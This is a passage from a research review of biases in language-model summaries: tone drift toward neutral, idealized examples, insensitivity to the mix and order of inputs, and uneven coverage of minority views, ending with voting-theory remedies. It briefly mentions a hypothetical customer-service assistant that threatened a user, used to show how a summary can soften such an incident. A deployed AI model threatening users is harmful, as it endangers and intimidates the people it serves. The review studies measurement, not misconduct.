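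The direction of the changes in tone matters more than their number. Nearly all the changes were to or from neutral. Among GPT-3.5's summaries of reviews, 11.3 percent made a positive or negative review neutral and 3.1 percent did the reverse, so the share of neutral texts rose by 8.2 percentage points. An analyst who counted sentiment from the summaries would therefore overcount neutral reviews. About a quarter of the interview summaries changed tone, but the changes largely cancelled out, and the share of negative texts fell by only 2.6 points.

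These results can be reconciled with the 2023 experiments, in which negative content survived better. Those experiments measured which information remains, whereas the studies of browsers and reviews measured how the text sounds. A summary can keep the worst event in a story and describe it calmly. In the example of the customer-service assistant, a model might devote half the summary to the one threat and call it "an inappropriate remark about the user's employer". Readers would then overestimate how common such behavior is and underestimate how serious it was.

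The difference could also be due to the models, since developers may have trained the newer ones to write more calmly, or to the material, since short stories written for psychology experiments are unlike political news. To settle it, researchers would have to track whether a negative event is kept and how strongly it is worded in the same summaries.

### Typical examples that are better than typical

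Summaries often include an example meant to represent the rest. Models may choose examples closer to an ideal than to the average, as Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) found in *Exploring Value Biases*.

In their clearest experiment, the researchers invented a hobby called glubbing and gave GPT-4 a list of 100 people's weekly hours, drawn from a distribution with a mean of 45. Each number came with a grade. One prompt described the hobby as healthy and gave better grades for more hours, while another described it as harmful and gave better grades for fewer. When asked for the average, GPT-4 was accurate in both cases. When asked for the first number that came to mind, it gave answers that averaged 46.7 for the healthy hobby and 36.5 for the harmful one. The shift was larger for the harmful hobby, at 8.5 hours below the mean, compared with 1.7 above it for the healthy one. It disappeared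 when the researchers left out the grades or assigned them at random.

Their test with real quantities is less convincing. For 24 of 36 quantities, such as hours of television per day, GPT-4's spontaneous answer was on the ideal side of its own estimate of the average. But many of the answers were close to 3 whatever the question, including 3.7 calories a day and 3.35 percent of students cheating on an exam. The ideal was below the average for most of the quantities, so a tendency to give small numbers would look like a shift toward the ideal.

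In a third experiment, GPT-4 rated descriptions of things such as teachers, hospitals and cars on how average, how ideal and how prototypical they were. For 39 of 46 descriptions, the prototypicality rating differed from the averageness rating in the direction of the ideal. One of the three questions used to rate prototypicality asked how "good" an example the description was, which may have led GPT-4 to judge quality. A later version of the work, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025), reports the same shift toward the ideal for concepts in public health and economics.

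*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that models trained to follow instructions can describe how common different answers are, but their individual answers do not occur in those proportions. The errors carry over into any total computed from the answers.

If the same thing happens with texts, a model asked for "a typical conversation" may pick one that went better than most. A developer could then get a summary that pairs a flattering example of normal behavior with a dramatic account of a failure. This is an extrapolation, because none of these experiments asked a model to choose from a collection of long texts. Developers can easily avoid the risk by having code pick the example at random from the texts that share the attribute.

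### Varying only the vividness

A direct test would hold an item's frequency fixed within a large collection and vary only how vivid it is. None of the studies above does this, although Ghafouri and Ferrara came close on a very small scale. They combined their five posts about changing jobs into one text, which gave the model the same facts at five levels of intensity, once each. Over 100 retellings, the rating of the most intense passage in the text fell from 6.85 to 2.51 on the seven-point scale, and the rating of the least intense fell from 2.31 to 1.22. They conclude that the retelling selectively destroyed the intense content.

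The numbers aren't quite enough to establish that. The scale starts at 1, so the calmest passage's score could have fallen by at most 1.31 points, and it fell by 1.09. More importantly, the peak would drop in the same way whether the model left out the most excited post or reworded it. All five posts contained the same facts, so the facts that survived can't be traced to particular posts.

Their experiment with political arguments suggests that a test needs many items at once. They wrote four arguments about allowing apartment buildings in areas of single-family homes and four about inviting a controversial speaker to a university. Half were of a kind that people find persuasive, and half were weaker. When all four arguments on an issue appeared in one text, the strong ones kept 25 percent of their key content after 100 steps and the weak ones kept 14 percent. When each argument went through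 a chain by itself, strong and weak ones differed little. The environmental argument for apartments, a weak one, kept 34 percent alone and 14 percent alongside the others. With only eight arguments, the difference between strong and weak ones in how much they lost by appearing with others was not statistically significant. But if the pattern is real, tests on one item at a time will miss much of the extra weight that some items get in a collection.

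Experiments on people could guide the design of a test for whether language models give vivid items extra weight. In *From Storytelling to Facebook*, 1,080 participants retold short stories in chains of three. Each story had two versions that differed in one detail. For example, both versions of one story reported 500 cases of an infectious disease at a hospital, but only one traced the outbreak to contaminated feces.

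To test a language model, a researcher could use 1,000 reviews of a phone charger, 50 of which report that it stopped working after two weeks. In the plain version, those 50 reviews describe the failure without further detail. In the vivid version, they add that the charger failed in the middle of a daughter's birthday party or the night before a job interview. The other 950 reviews are identical in both versions. The researcher shuffles the reviews, keeping the same order in both versions, has the model summarize each version, then repeats the process with new shuffles. People who see only a summary then estimate how many of the 1,000 customers had the problem.

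By the formula at the start of this section, the relative weight of the vivid wording is

[ẑ_vivid / (1 − ẑ_vivid)] / [ẑ_plain / (1 − ẑ_plain)]

If readers infer 5 percent from the plain version and 15 percent from the vivid one, the odds ratio is about 3.4, so the vivid wording has more than tripled the weight of each complaint. If the summaries state the count correctly, both estimates will be 5 percent and the ratio will be 1, however much space the birthday party takes up. For this reason, it also helps to record how many words of each summary are about the problem, and whether the summary mentions it at all. Detecting a rise in mentions from 50 to 70 percent of summaries would take about 93 summaries of each version, at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power.

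The two versions of a complaint should be equally long, because longer texts may get more weight for their length alone. The vivid details also must not make the problem more serious. A charger that catches fire is more vivid than one that stops working, but it is also more dangerous, so a summary may be right to give it more space. To separate the effect of vividness from the effects of negative and unusual content, the researcher could add versions in which the 50 reviews contain vivid praise or a strange but harmless detail, such as a parrot that imitates the charger's beep. The researcher should also vary the number of altered reviews from one to several hundred, because extra weight that hardly matters for a common complaint could make a single incident look like a pattern.

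## Whether the summary changes when the mix of inputs changes

The test just described varies the wording of a fixed number of complaints, while the composition test varies the number. DeYoung and colleagues ran the composition and order tests on 15 summarizers. The newest was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the scores are out of date, but the study is still the most direct attempt to answer the question.

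### The film and medical reviews

The first dataset contains critics' reviews of 9,095 films from the website Rotten Tomatoes, with about 27 reviews per film. The true value z for a film is the share of its reviews that the site's staff classed as positive. The staff also write a short consensus for each film, which served as the human benchmark. The reviews for a film total only about 820 tokens, so trouble with long inputs is unlikely to explain the results.

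The second dataset has about 2,600 medical reviews from the Cochrane Collaboration, a nonprofit that evaluates treatments. Each covers about six clinical trials on average and includes a meta-analysis, a calculation that pools the trials and gives more weight to the precise ones. Here z is whether the meta-analysis found a statistically significant effect.

A small language model, BERT, scored the sentiment of each film summary, and a program called RobotReviewer classified each medical summary by whether it reported a significant effect. RobotReviewer's classifications of the human-written summaries matched the meta-analysis 68.6 percent of the time. A program that always answered "no effect" would have been right just as often on one held-out part of the data, where only 31.4 percent of reviews reported a significant effect. The film results therefore deserve much more weight.

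On the films, GPT-4's summaries reached an R² of 0.808, compared with 0.697 for the human-written ones. (R² is the share of the variation in z explained by a straight-line fit to the sentiment scores.) The other 14 summarizers all scored lower than people, from 0.158 to 0.611. On the medical reviews, GPT-4 matched the meta-analysis 64.0 percent of the time, less often than the human summaries did, but it scored higher than they did, 0.628 to 0.577, on a version of the F1 score that gives equal weight to reviews with and without an effect.

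GPT-4 may have outscored people on the films partly because its summaries were longer. They averaged 133 tokens, compared with about 31 for the human ones, and a longer text gives the scorer more information. The human score also reflects the scorer's own mistakes, so a person who captured every film's reception perfectly in one sentence might not have scored much higher.

### Shuffling and deleting reviews

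To test the effect of order, DeYoung and colleagues shuffled each set of inputs 100 times and had each model summarize every version. To save money, they tested GPT-4 on only 100 sets, with ten orderings each. They then subtracted each film's average sentiment from the scores of its summaries. If order made no difference, every result would be zero, but the results spread fairly widely. The same reviews could thus produce a more positive or more negative summary depending on their order. In the medical reviews, reordering the inputs sometimes reversed the conclusion about whether a treatment worked. GPT-4 varied less than most of the other models there, and some of its variation may have been random, since the study describes no baseline of repeated runs in one fixed order.

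Individual summaries can change in this way even when their average quality stays the same, as it did for most of the datasets in *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization*.

For the composition test, DeYoung and colleagues took films with mixed reviews and deleted 10 percent of the positive reviews, then 20 percent, and so on until none remained. They did the same with the negative reviews. If a film has 16 positive and 11 negative reviews, z, the share of reviews that are positive, starts at 59 percent. Deleting eight positive reviews lowers it to 8/19, or 42 percent, and deleting all 16 lowers it to zero.

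| Summarizer | R² with all reviews | R² with some reviews deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.808 | 0.457 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.611 | 0.551 |
| PRIMERA | 0.608 | 0.572 |
| QT | 0.592 | 0.634 |
| AceSum | 0.158 | 0.177 |

GPT-4 fell from first place to ninth. On the films, it accounted for almost all of the substantial drop in performance that DeYoung and colleagues report. No other summarizer lost more than 0.06, and seven of the 15 improved slightly.

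R² doesn't measure whether the summaries moved far enough. If every summary moved exactly half as far as the reviews did, the points would still lie on a straight line and R² would be 1. The slope of that line does measure this, but DeYoung and colleagues show it only in graphs. The models' lines are generally flatter than the one for human-written summaries, which has a slope of about 1. The graphs also show that the models' summaries jump between positive and negative and don't reflect smaller changes in the mix.

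The medical version used 139 reviews with conflicting trials. The researchers removed trials until the meta-analysis result should have reversed. GPT-4's F1 score fell from 0.628 on the full set to 0.511 on these altered inputs, while some of the smaller models scored slightly higher. Because RobotReviewer was the judge, it is hard to conclude much from either result.

### What a slope below 1 does to an estimate

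Suppose that a company fixes a fault, and the share of its reviews that complain falls from 60 to 20 percent. If summaries pull every proportion halfway toward 50 percent, then

ẑ = 0.5 + 0.5 × (z − 0.5)

and someone who reads a summary from before the fix and one from after it will think that complaints fell from 55 to 35 percent. The fix looks half as effective as it was. The distortion is worst for rare problems, since a complaint in 2 percent of reviews would seem to be in 26 percent. An analyst who knew the slope could work backward to z, but any error in reading ẑ would double.

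This formula is one of two in Araújo (2026), *Response-Aware Coarse-Graining in Summary-Mediated Opinion Dynamics*. It represents summaries that make unequal camps look more evenly matched. The other represents summaries that exaggerate the majority, by raising the odds to a power a greater than 1:

ẑ / (1 − ẑ) = [z / (1 − z)]^a

If a is 2, a 60 percent majority looks like 69 percent, and a 90 percent majority looks like 99 percent. Araújo did not fit either formula to a real language model.

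The jumps in the film summaries are another pattern. Suppose a summary reads as 30 percent positive when fewer than half of the reviews are positive, and as 70 percent positive otherwise. For collections spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent positive, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.6. But the summary moves by 40 points when the share of positive reviews rises from 48 to 52 percent, and doesn't change when the share rises from 55 to 95 percent. A company that summarized its reviews every month could see no change for a year and then a sudden reversal.

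### Measurement error and memory

Random mistakes by the sentiment scorer would scatter the points but wouldn't flatten the line. A scorer that avoided extreme values would flatten it, but it should also have flattened the line for the human-written summaries. This is decent evidence that the smaller models' flat slopes are real, because those models learned from the human summaries and imitate their style. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4, whose summaries are four times as long. The human line also comes from comparing different films. Nobody rewrote the human summaries after reviews were deleted, so people might have failed that test too.

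GPT-4 may also have remembered the films. Its prompt named each one, and its training data probably included their published scores. DeYoung and colleagues mention memorization as a possible cause, and it would explain both GPT-4's high score and its fall. Let m be the reception that the model remembers, and suppose that it blends this with the reviews in the prompt:

ẑ = s × z + (1 − s) × m

When all the reviews are present, a film's remembered reception, m, is nearly equal to the share of positive reviews, z, so the summary looks accurate whatever s is. But suppose s is 0.5, which gives m and z equal weight, and 60 percent of a film's reviews were positive. Deleting all the positive reviews then lowers ẑ only to 30 percent, when an accurate summary would be at zero. Because m differs from film to film, the points also scatter and R² falls, which would not happen if the model pulled every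 film toward the same middle value. The test used only films with mixed reviews, though, so m can't have varied much.

The prompt is another possible cause. GPT-4 was instructed to act as a professional critic and write an "opinionated summary" in its own words, which encourages a verdict and perhaps the model's own view of the film. A new experiment could hide the films' identities, ask explicitly for the balance of opinion, and replace reviews instead of deleting them to keep their number constant.

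### Newer models and real websites

No one seems to have published a repeat of the deletion test with a current model. Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) ran the closest experiment, on clinical evidence, in *MedMeta*. They gave seven models the abstracts of the studies behind 81 published meta-analyses and asked for the overall conclusion. In one condition, they reversed the factual claims in every abstract. Three model judges scored the conclusions from 0 to 5 against the published ones. The reversal lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 3.16 to 1.01 and o4-mini's from 2.79 to 1.19, as the models drew coherent but false conclusions from the false evidence.

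Ha and colleagues count this as a failure to reject misinformation, but it passes as a composition test because the conclusions changed with the inputs. It also suggests that the model's prior knowledge had limited influence. Gemini scored 2.90 when it had only the title and reasoned step by step, so it knew a fair amount about the right answers, yet the reversed abstracts overrode that knowledge. However, a complete reversal is the easiest form of the test, because a model that switches abruptly from one verdict to the other when the mix of inputs passes the halfway mark would also pass.

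Partial agreement among sources is harder for models to summarize. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, gave 24 models the studies behind 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews, such as whether a treatment raised or lowered the risk of a stroke. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 92 percent of the time when every study on its own supported their answer, but only 41 percent when none did. Reviewers can properly reach a conclusion that no single study supports, for example when several small trials become convincing once pooled. The models did worst when the right answer was that the effect was uncertain, an answer they tended not to give. This resembles the jumps between verdicts in the film summaries. However, Polzak and colleagues compared different questions and did not vary the mix of studies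 for any one of them, so the questions with less agreement may have been harder for other reasons.

Summaries on real websites may understate the differences between products. *Soft Deception by Design* (Quan and Shen, 2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. On a sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was as large as 0.4 for bad hotels and about 0.2 for good ones, so hotels looked more alike in the summaries than in the reviews. This would happen if the slope were below 1, meaning that a summary's score changes by less than the score of the reviews it covers.

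But the scoring tool, VADER, could have the same effect. It adds up the values of the positive and negative words in a text and converts the total x to x/√(x² + 15). If eight one-line reviews each contain a single word worth +2 and two contain a single word worth −2, the ten reviews average 0.28 when scored separately but get 0.95 when scored as one text. A summary that combined many guests' comments in exactly the right proportions could therefore look far more positive than the average review. When scores are this close to the maximum of 1, the scores of good and bad hotels can't differ much.

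Older summarizers erred in the other direction. Lei, Song and colleagues (2024) found in *Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* that these systems exaggerated the majority view in Amazon reviews. The majority was usually positive, and so were most of the reviews the models had trained on, so they may just have been too positive about everything. GPT-4 matched the reviews more closely. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical gap between the sentiment of the reviews and that of the summary was 0.20 for GPT-4 and 0.33 for the worst of the older systems.

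Somewhat newer models can still favor the answer that more documents support. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B on 200 questions that each had two correct answers. One document always supported the first answer. As the number of documents supporting the second rose from one to three, the model left out the first answer more often, and its performance fell by up to 8 percent.

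The effect of adding texts also depends on how much they repeat each other. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B one document on each side of a question and then added more. Paraphrases of the same document soon stopped having much effect, while distinct documents kept more of their influence. Discounting paraphrases is sensible if one person wrote them all, but if 50 customers independently report the same fault in similar words, each report should count.

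Amazon's summaries seem to give more weight to points that many reviews repeat. Zhai and Ching (2026) found in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* that the summaries are more positive, relative to the average star rating, for products that are more likely to have fake reviews. Amazon's system extracts keywords that many reviews mention and ignores reviews that mention none of them, and fake reviews tend to be long and similar to one another. The system chains several models together, so this result may not apply to summaries that one model writes in a single pass. Zhai and Ching also had to infer which products had fake reviews, partly from indirect signs such as whether Amazon was the seller.

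Some evaluations could not detect a summary that stays the same when the mix of inputs changes. *OpinioRAG* (2025) checks whether a summary's sentiment about, for example, a hotel's breakfast matches the predominant sentiment in the reviews, so praise for the breakfast passes whether 55 or 95 percent of guests liked it. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* has a similar limit when it compares common and uncommon opinions, because it measures coverage.

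### Choosing among several drafts

DeYoung and colleagues also proposed a remedy. The model writes five different summaries, a separate program estimates z from the individual texts, and code picks the summary whose score is closest to the estimate. For film reviews, a second BERT model labelled each one as positive or negative, and the share labelled positive was the estimate.

This raised R² from 0.608 to 0.749 for PRIMERA and from 0.158 to 0.566 for AceSum. GPT-4 barely improved, from 0.808 to 0.814. With the true share of positive reviews as the target, PRIMERA reached 0.890 and GPT-4 0.914. The models could often write a summary with about the right message, but it wasn't the one they produced by default.

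These gains are probably overstated, because the same scorer that chose the summaries also graded them. For one comedy with a target of 37 percent, two of the five drafts were identical except that one ended with a stray fragment, "The script". The fragment lowered that draft's score from 0.434 to 0.406, which got it selected. In a blind comparison of 100 pairs of PRIMERA summaries, two of the researchers significantly preferred the selected ones, but the pairs came from the 20 percent of cases in which the two versions differed most. The gains also come from the original sets of reviews, so they don't show that selection would have corrected GPT-4's summaries after the deletions.

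For the medical reviews, the target was a majority vote of the trials. If none of the five drafts agreed with the vote, the system abstained and produced no summary. GPT-4 abstained 45 percent of the time, and the F1 score of the remaining summaries rose only from 0.628 to 0.653. A majority vote is also a poor target. Five small trials may each find a promising effect that is not statistically significant. The vote is then unanimous for "no effect", even though the pooled result may be significant.

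Later methods use the same kind of target during training or revision. Lei and colleagues trained a model with a reward for matching the sentiment of the reviews, which cut the typical gap from 0.215 to 0.182. In *REFER* (2025), one model estimates how frequent each opinion is, another compares a draft with those estimates, and a third revises the draft to fit. Each of these methods needs a good estimate of z from a source other than the summary, and an analyst who has such an estimate can state it in the summary.

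## How well summaries cover minority views

A summary can get the balance of opinion right without saying what the minority thinks. Suppose that 90 percent of an app's reviews are positive and the rest come from blind customers who can't use it with a screen reader. "About 90 percent of reviewers liked the app" gives the correct share and would pass the order and composition tests for sentiment, but it lacks coverage because it leaves out the blind customers' problem. Researchers mostly study coverage by comparing groups of texts, such as positive and negative reviews or left- and right-leaning articles.

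### Three measures

Most early studies used Proportional Representation, which requires each group's share of the summary to match its share of the collection. For every group k,

(summary sentences from group k) / (all summary sentences) = (texts from group k) / (all texts)

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*, point out that this rule fails when texts repeat each other. Suppose six of eight hotel reviews praise the view, one complains about noise and one about cold water. A summary with one sentence on each point includes everything the guests said, but only a third of its sentences are positive, compared with three quarters of the reviews. To match the proportions in the reviews, it would have to praise the view six times, or praise it three times and drop one of the complaints.

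Li and colleagues propose a measure called Equal Coverage instead. GPT-3.5 splits the summary into simple sentences that each state one fact. A smaller model then estimates the probability that a given text supports each sentence, and the text's coverage is the average of these probabilities. Let p(d,s) be the average coverage of all the texts and p(d,s|a=k) the average for group k. With K groups,

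Equal Coverage = (1/K) × the sum over groups of |p(d,s) − p(d,s|a=k)|

A score of 0 means the summary covers every group equally. The three-sentence hotel summary scores 0 because each review supports exactly one of its sentences.

Now suppose that another summary covers the six positive reviews at 0.5 and the two negative ones at 0.2. Then

overall coverage = (6 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.2) / 8 = 0.425

Equal Coverage = (|0.425 − 0.5| + |0.425 − 0.2|) / 2 = (0.075 + 0.225) / 2 = 0.15

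A poor summary can still get a low score. "The guests stayed at a hotel" scores 0 because every review supports it, and a summary that no review supports also scores 0. In addition, the score depends on how much of the summary a text supports, not how much of the text appears in the summary. A review that lists five faults can therefore get the same coverage as any other even if the summary mentions only one of them.

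Coverage Parity, the third measure, looks for a consistent lean across many summaries. For each text, it takes the difference between that text's coverage and the average for its collection. It then averages these differences over all the texts of group k in every collection, which gives E(C_k), and

Coverage Parity = (1/K) × the sum over groups of |E(C_k)|

Differences in opposite directions cancel out in Coverage Parity but not in Equal Coverage. For example, a website might have as many positive reviews as negative ones for every product. System A always covers the negative reviews 0.02 more than average and the positive ones 0.02 less, so it scores 0.02 on both measures. System B is off by 0.08, but it favors the negative reviews for half of the products and the positive reviews for the other half, so it scores 0.08 on Equal Coverage and 0 on Coverage Parity. Each of B's summaries is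 four times as far off as A's, but B has no overall lean, while A pushes shoppers in the same direction on every page.

Li and colleagues compared Equal Coverage with Proportional Representation by picking 25 summaries of Amazon reviews on which the two measures gave conflicting results and asking people how fair each summary was. People's judgments matched Equal Coverage in 17 cases and Proportional Representation in 8. This is modest support for Equal Coverage, and it comes from short reviews and a single summarizer.

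### Which groups the models favored

Li and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, so their results describe models as of 2024. Each of the five datasets had 300 collections of 4 to 30 texts, and the summaries were 50 or 100 words long.

| Texts | Most over-represented group | Most under-represented group |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | Negative (all 13 models) | Positive (11 models) or neutral (2) |
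| Tweets, by political leaning | Left (all 13) | Center (all 13) |
| News articles, by political leaning | Right (10) or center (3) | Left (all 13) |
| Tweets, by stance | In favor (all 13) | Against (all 13) |
| News articles, by stance | Against (all 13) | In favor (all 13) |

The same models favored the left when summarizing tweets and mostly favored the right when summarizing news articles, so a fixed political preference can't explain this pattern. How each group writes in each medium probably matters more.

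The first row is also easy to misread because Li and colleagues deliberately tested as many mostly negative collections of reviews as mostly positive ones, and the models tended to favor whichever side was larger. They give separate figures for six models. When most reviews were negative, all six covered the positive minority less than average, by 0.034 to 0.077. When most were positive, five of the six covered the negative minority less than average, by 0.005 to 0.049. Li and colleagues advise shoppers that summaries may over-represent negative reviews, but for a product with mostly positive reviews, the bigger concern is that the summary neglects the complaints.

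On Equal Coverage, where lower scores are better, sentences picked at random from the sources did about as well as the best model or better in every dataset. On news articles sorted by stance, random sentences scored 0.018, while the models scored between 0.112 and 0.142. The measure may favor random sentences, because a random sentence is often supported only by the article it came from. Coverage is then low for every group, so the gaps between groups can't be large.

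In a follow-up, *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025) trained three small models to write summaries that cover different groups more evenly. Each model wrote one summary from the full collection, a second without some of the texts from the group the first summary favored, and a third without some of the texts from the group the first summary neglected. Each model then learned to prefer the summary with the best Equal Coverage score to the one with the worst, and training gave more weight to examples that would correct an overall lean toward particular groups.

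Averaged over three datasets, the new training method cut Coverage Parity scores, which measure consistent lean across summaries, by 62 to 73 percent. It cut Equal Coverage scores, which measure unevenness within individual summaries, by only 12 to 21 percent. The same measure was used to select the training examples and to grade the results, so readers might notice less improvement than these figures suggest. When people compared the new method with a simpler training method, they found its summary fairer in 18 of 30 pairs and the other summary fairer in 9. Prompting the models for fairness instead of training them also improved the scores, but a model judge found that it made the summaries worse, especially those by Gemma 2.

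Instructions to be fair also had a drawback in political news. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) tested 13 open models on groups of articles from left, center and right outlets. The models under-represented centrist views when given an ordinary prompt. Prompts that asked for balance had mixed effects, and the resulting summaries mentioned a smaller share of the people, places and organizations in the articles. Medium-sized models, such as Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B, did best overall within their families. However, a classifier assigned a political leaning to each summary sentence, and it could easily mistake a partisan politician's quotation in a centrist article for a partisan view.

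### A test with thousands of opinions

These collections are small compared with those from a public consultation. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* used larger ones from the DeliberationBank dataset. The researchers asked ten questions, on subjects such as tariffs, tipping and refugees, and collected written opinions from 300 Americans on each, or 3,000 in all. Five models then wrote 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions.

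Another 4,500 people each wrote their opinion on one of the questions and judged a summary. They rated how well it reflected their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The first rating comes closest to measuring coverage. But these people's opinions weren't in the collection being summarized, so a low rating might only mean that nobody in the collection shared the rater's view.

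The researchers used the ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They then used it to score summaries from 18 models against every opinion in the input. Averaged over the four ratings, the scores ranged from 0.550 for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to 0.622 for GPT-5-mini. One step on the original five-point scale equals 0.125 on this scale, so the best and worst models differed by just over half a step.

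To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI had changed people's lives. They asked each participant whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. On tariffs, people who said yes got coverage scores up to 0.08 lower than everyone else, or almost two thirds of a step. On AI, an open-ended question without two opposing sides, the gap was about 0.02.

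The researchers also identified minority opinions statistically, by using software to represent each opinion's meaning as a list of numbers and pick out the roughly 10 percent that were most isolated from others with the same stance or topic. These outliers scored 0.03 lower than the rest on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI, while randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002. Across all ten original questions, the gap for outliers was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model, so switching models would hardly reduce it.

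The participants who felt they were in the minority were mostly not the ones whose answers were outliers. Of the people in at least one of these groups, fewer than 10 percent were in both. Two unrelated groups that each contained a tenth of the participants would overlap by about 5 percent on this measure, so feeling in the minority had little to do with giving an unusual answer. One person who felt in the minority was unsure about the effect of tariffs and wanted more data, which many others also said. Another person, whose answer was an outlier, thought tariffs would restart conversations about race but did not feel in the minority.

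The random groups show that group size doesn't explain the gaps, but they don't show that the models were unfair. A short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave out most of what only one person said, such as one participant's account of using AI to help ferment kombucha. Even an ideal summary would probably cover outliers less than average. The gap for people who only felt unusual is more troubling, because their views were often common. The researchers suggest that these people expressed themselves less confidently or clearly, which made their opinions easier to overlook.

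### How far to trust the judge

All of these gaps are based on ratings from DeliberationJudge, not from people. The researchers built it because ordinary model judges agreed poorly with human raters. In the main test, the correlation between an ordinary model judge's ratings and people's never exceeded 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. GPT-5 later reached 0.42 on coverage after seeing five examples. DeliberationJudge averaged about 0.48 across the four ratings, but its correlation on coverage fell from 0.47 to 0.20 on two new topics.

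It is hard to say how bad these numbers are. Only one person judged each case, so the study can't show how well two people with the same opinion would agree, and no judge could be expected to agree with people much better than they agree with each other. Averaging over hundreds of opinions removes much of the random error, but not systematic error. If DeliberationJudge has trouble recognizing an unusual opinion in a summary, it will report a gap even when the summary covers that opinion well.

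The study contradicts itself about position effects. Its introduction lists order bias among the problems it identified, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study as evidence that summaries are sensitive to input order. But the study's results section reports no meaningful sensitivity to order, and its appendix shows no consistent trend in coverage by position for the two models tested. The appendix doesn't describe moving the same opinions to new positions, which would be a stronger test, so differences between the opinions could hide a small effect.

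Average scores rose as the number of opinions in the input grew from 10 to about 100, then leveled off. The researchers conclude that models fail to make use of larger collections. A simpler explanation is that the later opinions mostly repeat earlier ones. A view that 5 percent of people hold has a 40 percent chance of appearing at least once among 10 opinions and a 99 percent chance among 100, so opinions after the first 100 mainly add rarer views. A view that 1 percent hold has a 63 percent chance of appearing among 100 opinions and a 95 percent chance among 300, but so few people hold it that mentioning it in the summary would hardly change the average score. The plateau is therefore weak evidence about how well models cover small minorities in large collections.

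### Whether coverage should be proportional

Shandilya, Dash and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness for Whom?*, distinguish proportional representation, which gives each group space according to its size, from equal representation, which gives every group the same amount. If 900 people support a policy and 100 oppose it, an equal summary makes the public look evenly split. A proportional summary of 100 words gives the opponents ten words. A group of ten people would get only one word, which is too little to state its view.

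Shandilya and colleagues also asked six people to judge 15-tweet summaries. For tweets about the 2016 American election, they generally called a summary fair when it had similar numbers of tweets from each party's supporters. For tweets about the MeToo movement, the balance of male and female authors didn't predict their judgments, and they mostly cared whether the summary covered the different opinions. This suggests that evaluations should often compare groups of opinions rather than groups of authors. The study can't show whether readers prefer each group to get equal space or space in proportion to its share of the original tweets, because those tweets were evenly balanced in both cases.

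Stating the numbers resolves much of the conflict between equal and proportional space, as it did for the threat in the customer-service example. For the policy above, "Nine in ten supported the change; the rest feared that it would close rural clinics" represents both sides fairly. A summary should give readers an accurate sense of how common each view is, but allotting words in proportion to support is a poor rule.

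A summarizer must still choose which views to mention. Strong models may handle simple disagreements well by themselves. Aghaebe and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Qwen-14B could write reasonable summaries of conflicting film reviews, but the same methods worked much worse with some other models. To address this, they use code to combine the critics' opinions on aspects such as the script and pacing before a model writes anything. The code looks for the overall description that disagrees least with the critics as a whole.

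Whether a summary includes minority views depends on how the code measures disagreement. Suppose seven of ten critics liked a script, and the code adds up the conflicts for each verdict and picks the one with the fewest. It will pick "good script," which conflicts with three critics, over "bad script," which conflicts with seven. The summary will then leave out the three critics' view unless the code has a rule for preserving minority views, such as recording the split.

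### A guarantee for every large enough group

Such rules exist in voting theory, for electing a committee that represents a divided population. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) considers elections in which each voter approves any number of candidates. The obvious method, electing the k candidates with the most approvals, gives the majority every seat if 51 percent of voters approve the same k candidates and everyone else approves different ones.

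Justified representation rules this out. When n people choose k winners, it requires that if at least n/k of them all approve the same candidate, at least one person in that group approves a winner. The idea is that each winner represents n/k voters, so a group of that size deserves representation if its members agree on a candidate.

For a collection of opinions, the candidates are statements, and people approve the ones they agree with. Suppose 1,000 passengers comment on a bus service and a report has room for five statements, so the threshold is 200 people. Six hundred passengers all agree with the same five statements about high fares, another 250 agree that wheelchair users can't board, and the remaining 150 agree that the buses are noisy. Choosing the statements with the most approvals fills the report with the five about fares. Justified representation requires the report to include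 a statement that at least one of the 250 agrees with, which here is the one about wheelchair users.

A simple procedure always finds a suitable selection:

1. Choose the statement that the most people approve.
2. Set aside everyone who approves it.
3. Repeat with the people who are left until the report is full or everyone has a statement.

In the example, the procedure picks one statement about fares, then one about wheelchairs, then one about noise, leaving two places unfilled. To see why it never fails, suppose that after k choices a group of n/k people still agree on a statement but approve nothing in the report. That statement was available at every step, so each statement the procedure chose instead must have been approved by at least n/k people who had approved none of the earlier choices. The k choices would then cover all n people, which contradicts the assumption that some people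 approve nothing in the report.

Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, point out that justified representation doesn't require anyone to label people by politics, gender or anything else. The three coverage measures all need such labels. Under justified representation, groups are defined by what people agree on, so they can differ from one topic to the next. When Revel and colleagues applied the rule to comments about campus protests, more people approved of at least one selected comment, with little loss on other measures of quality.

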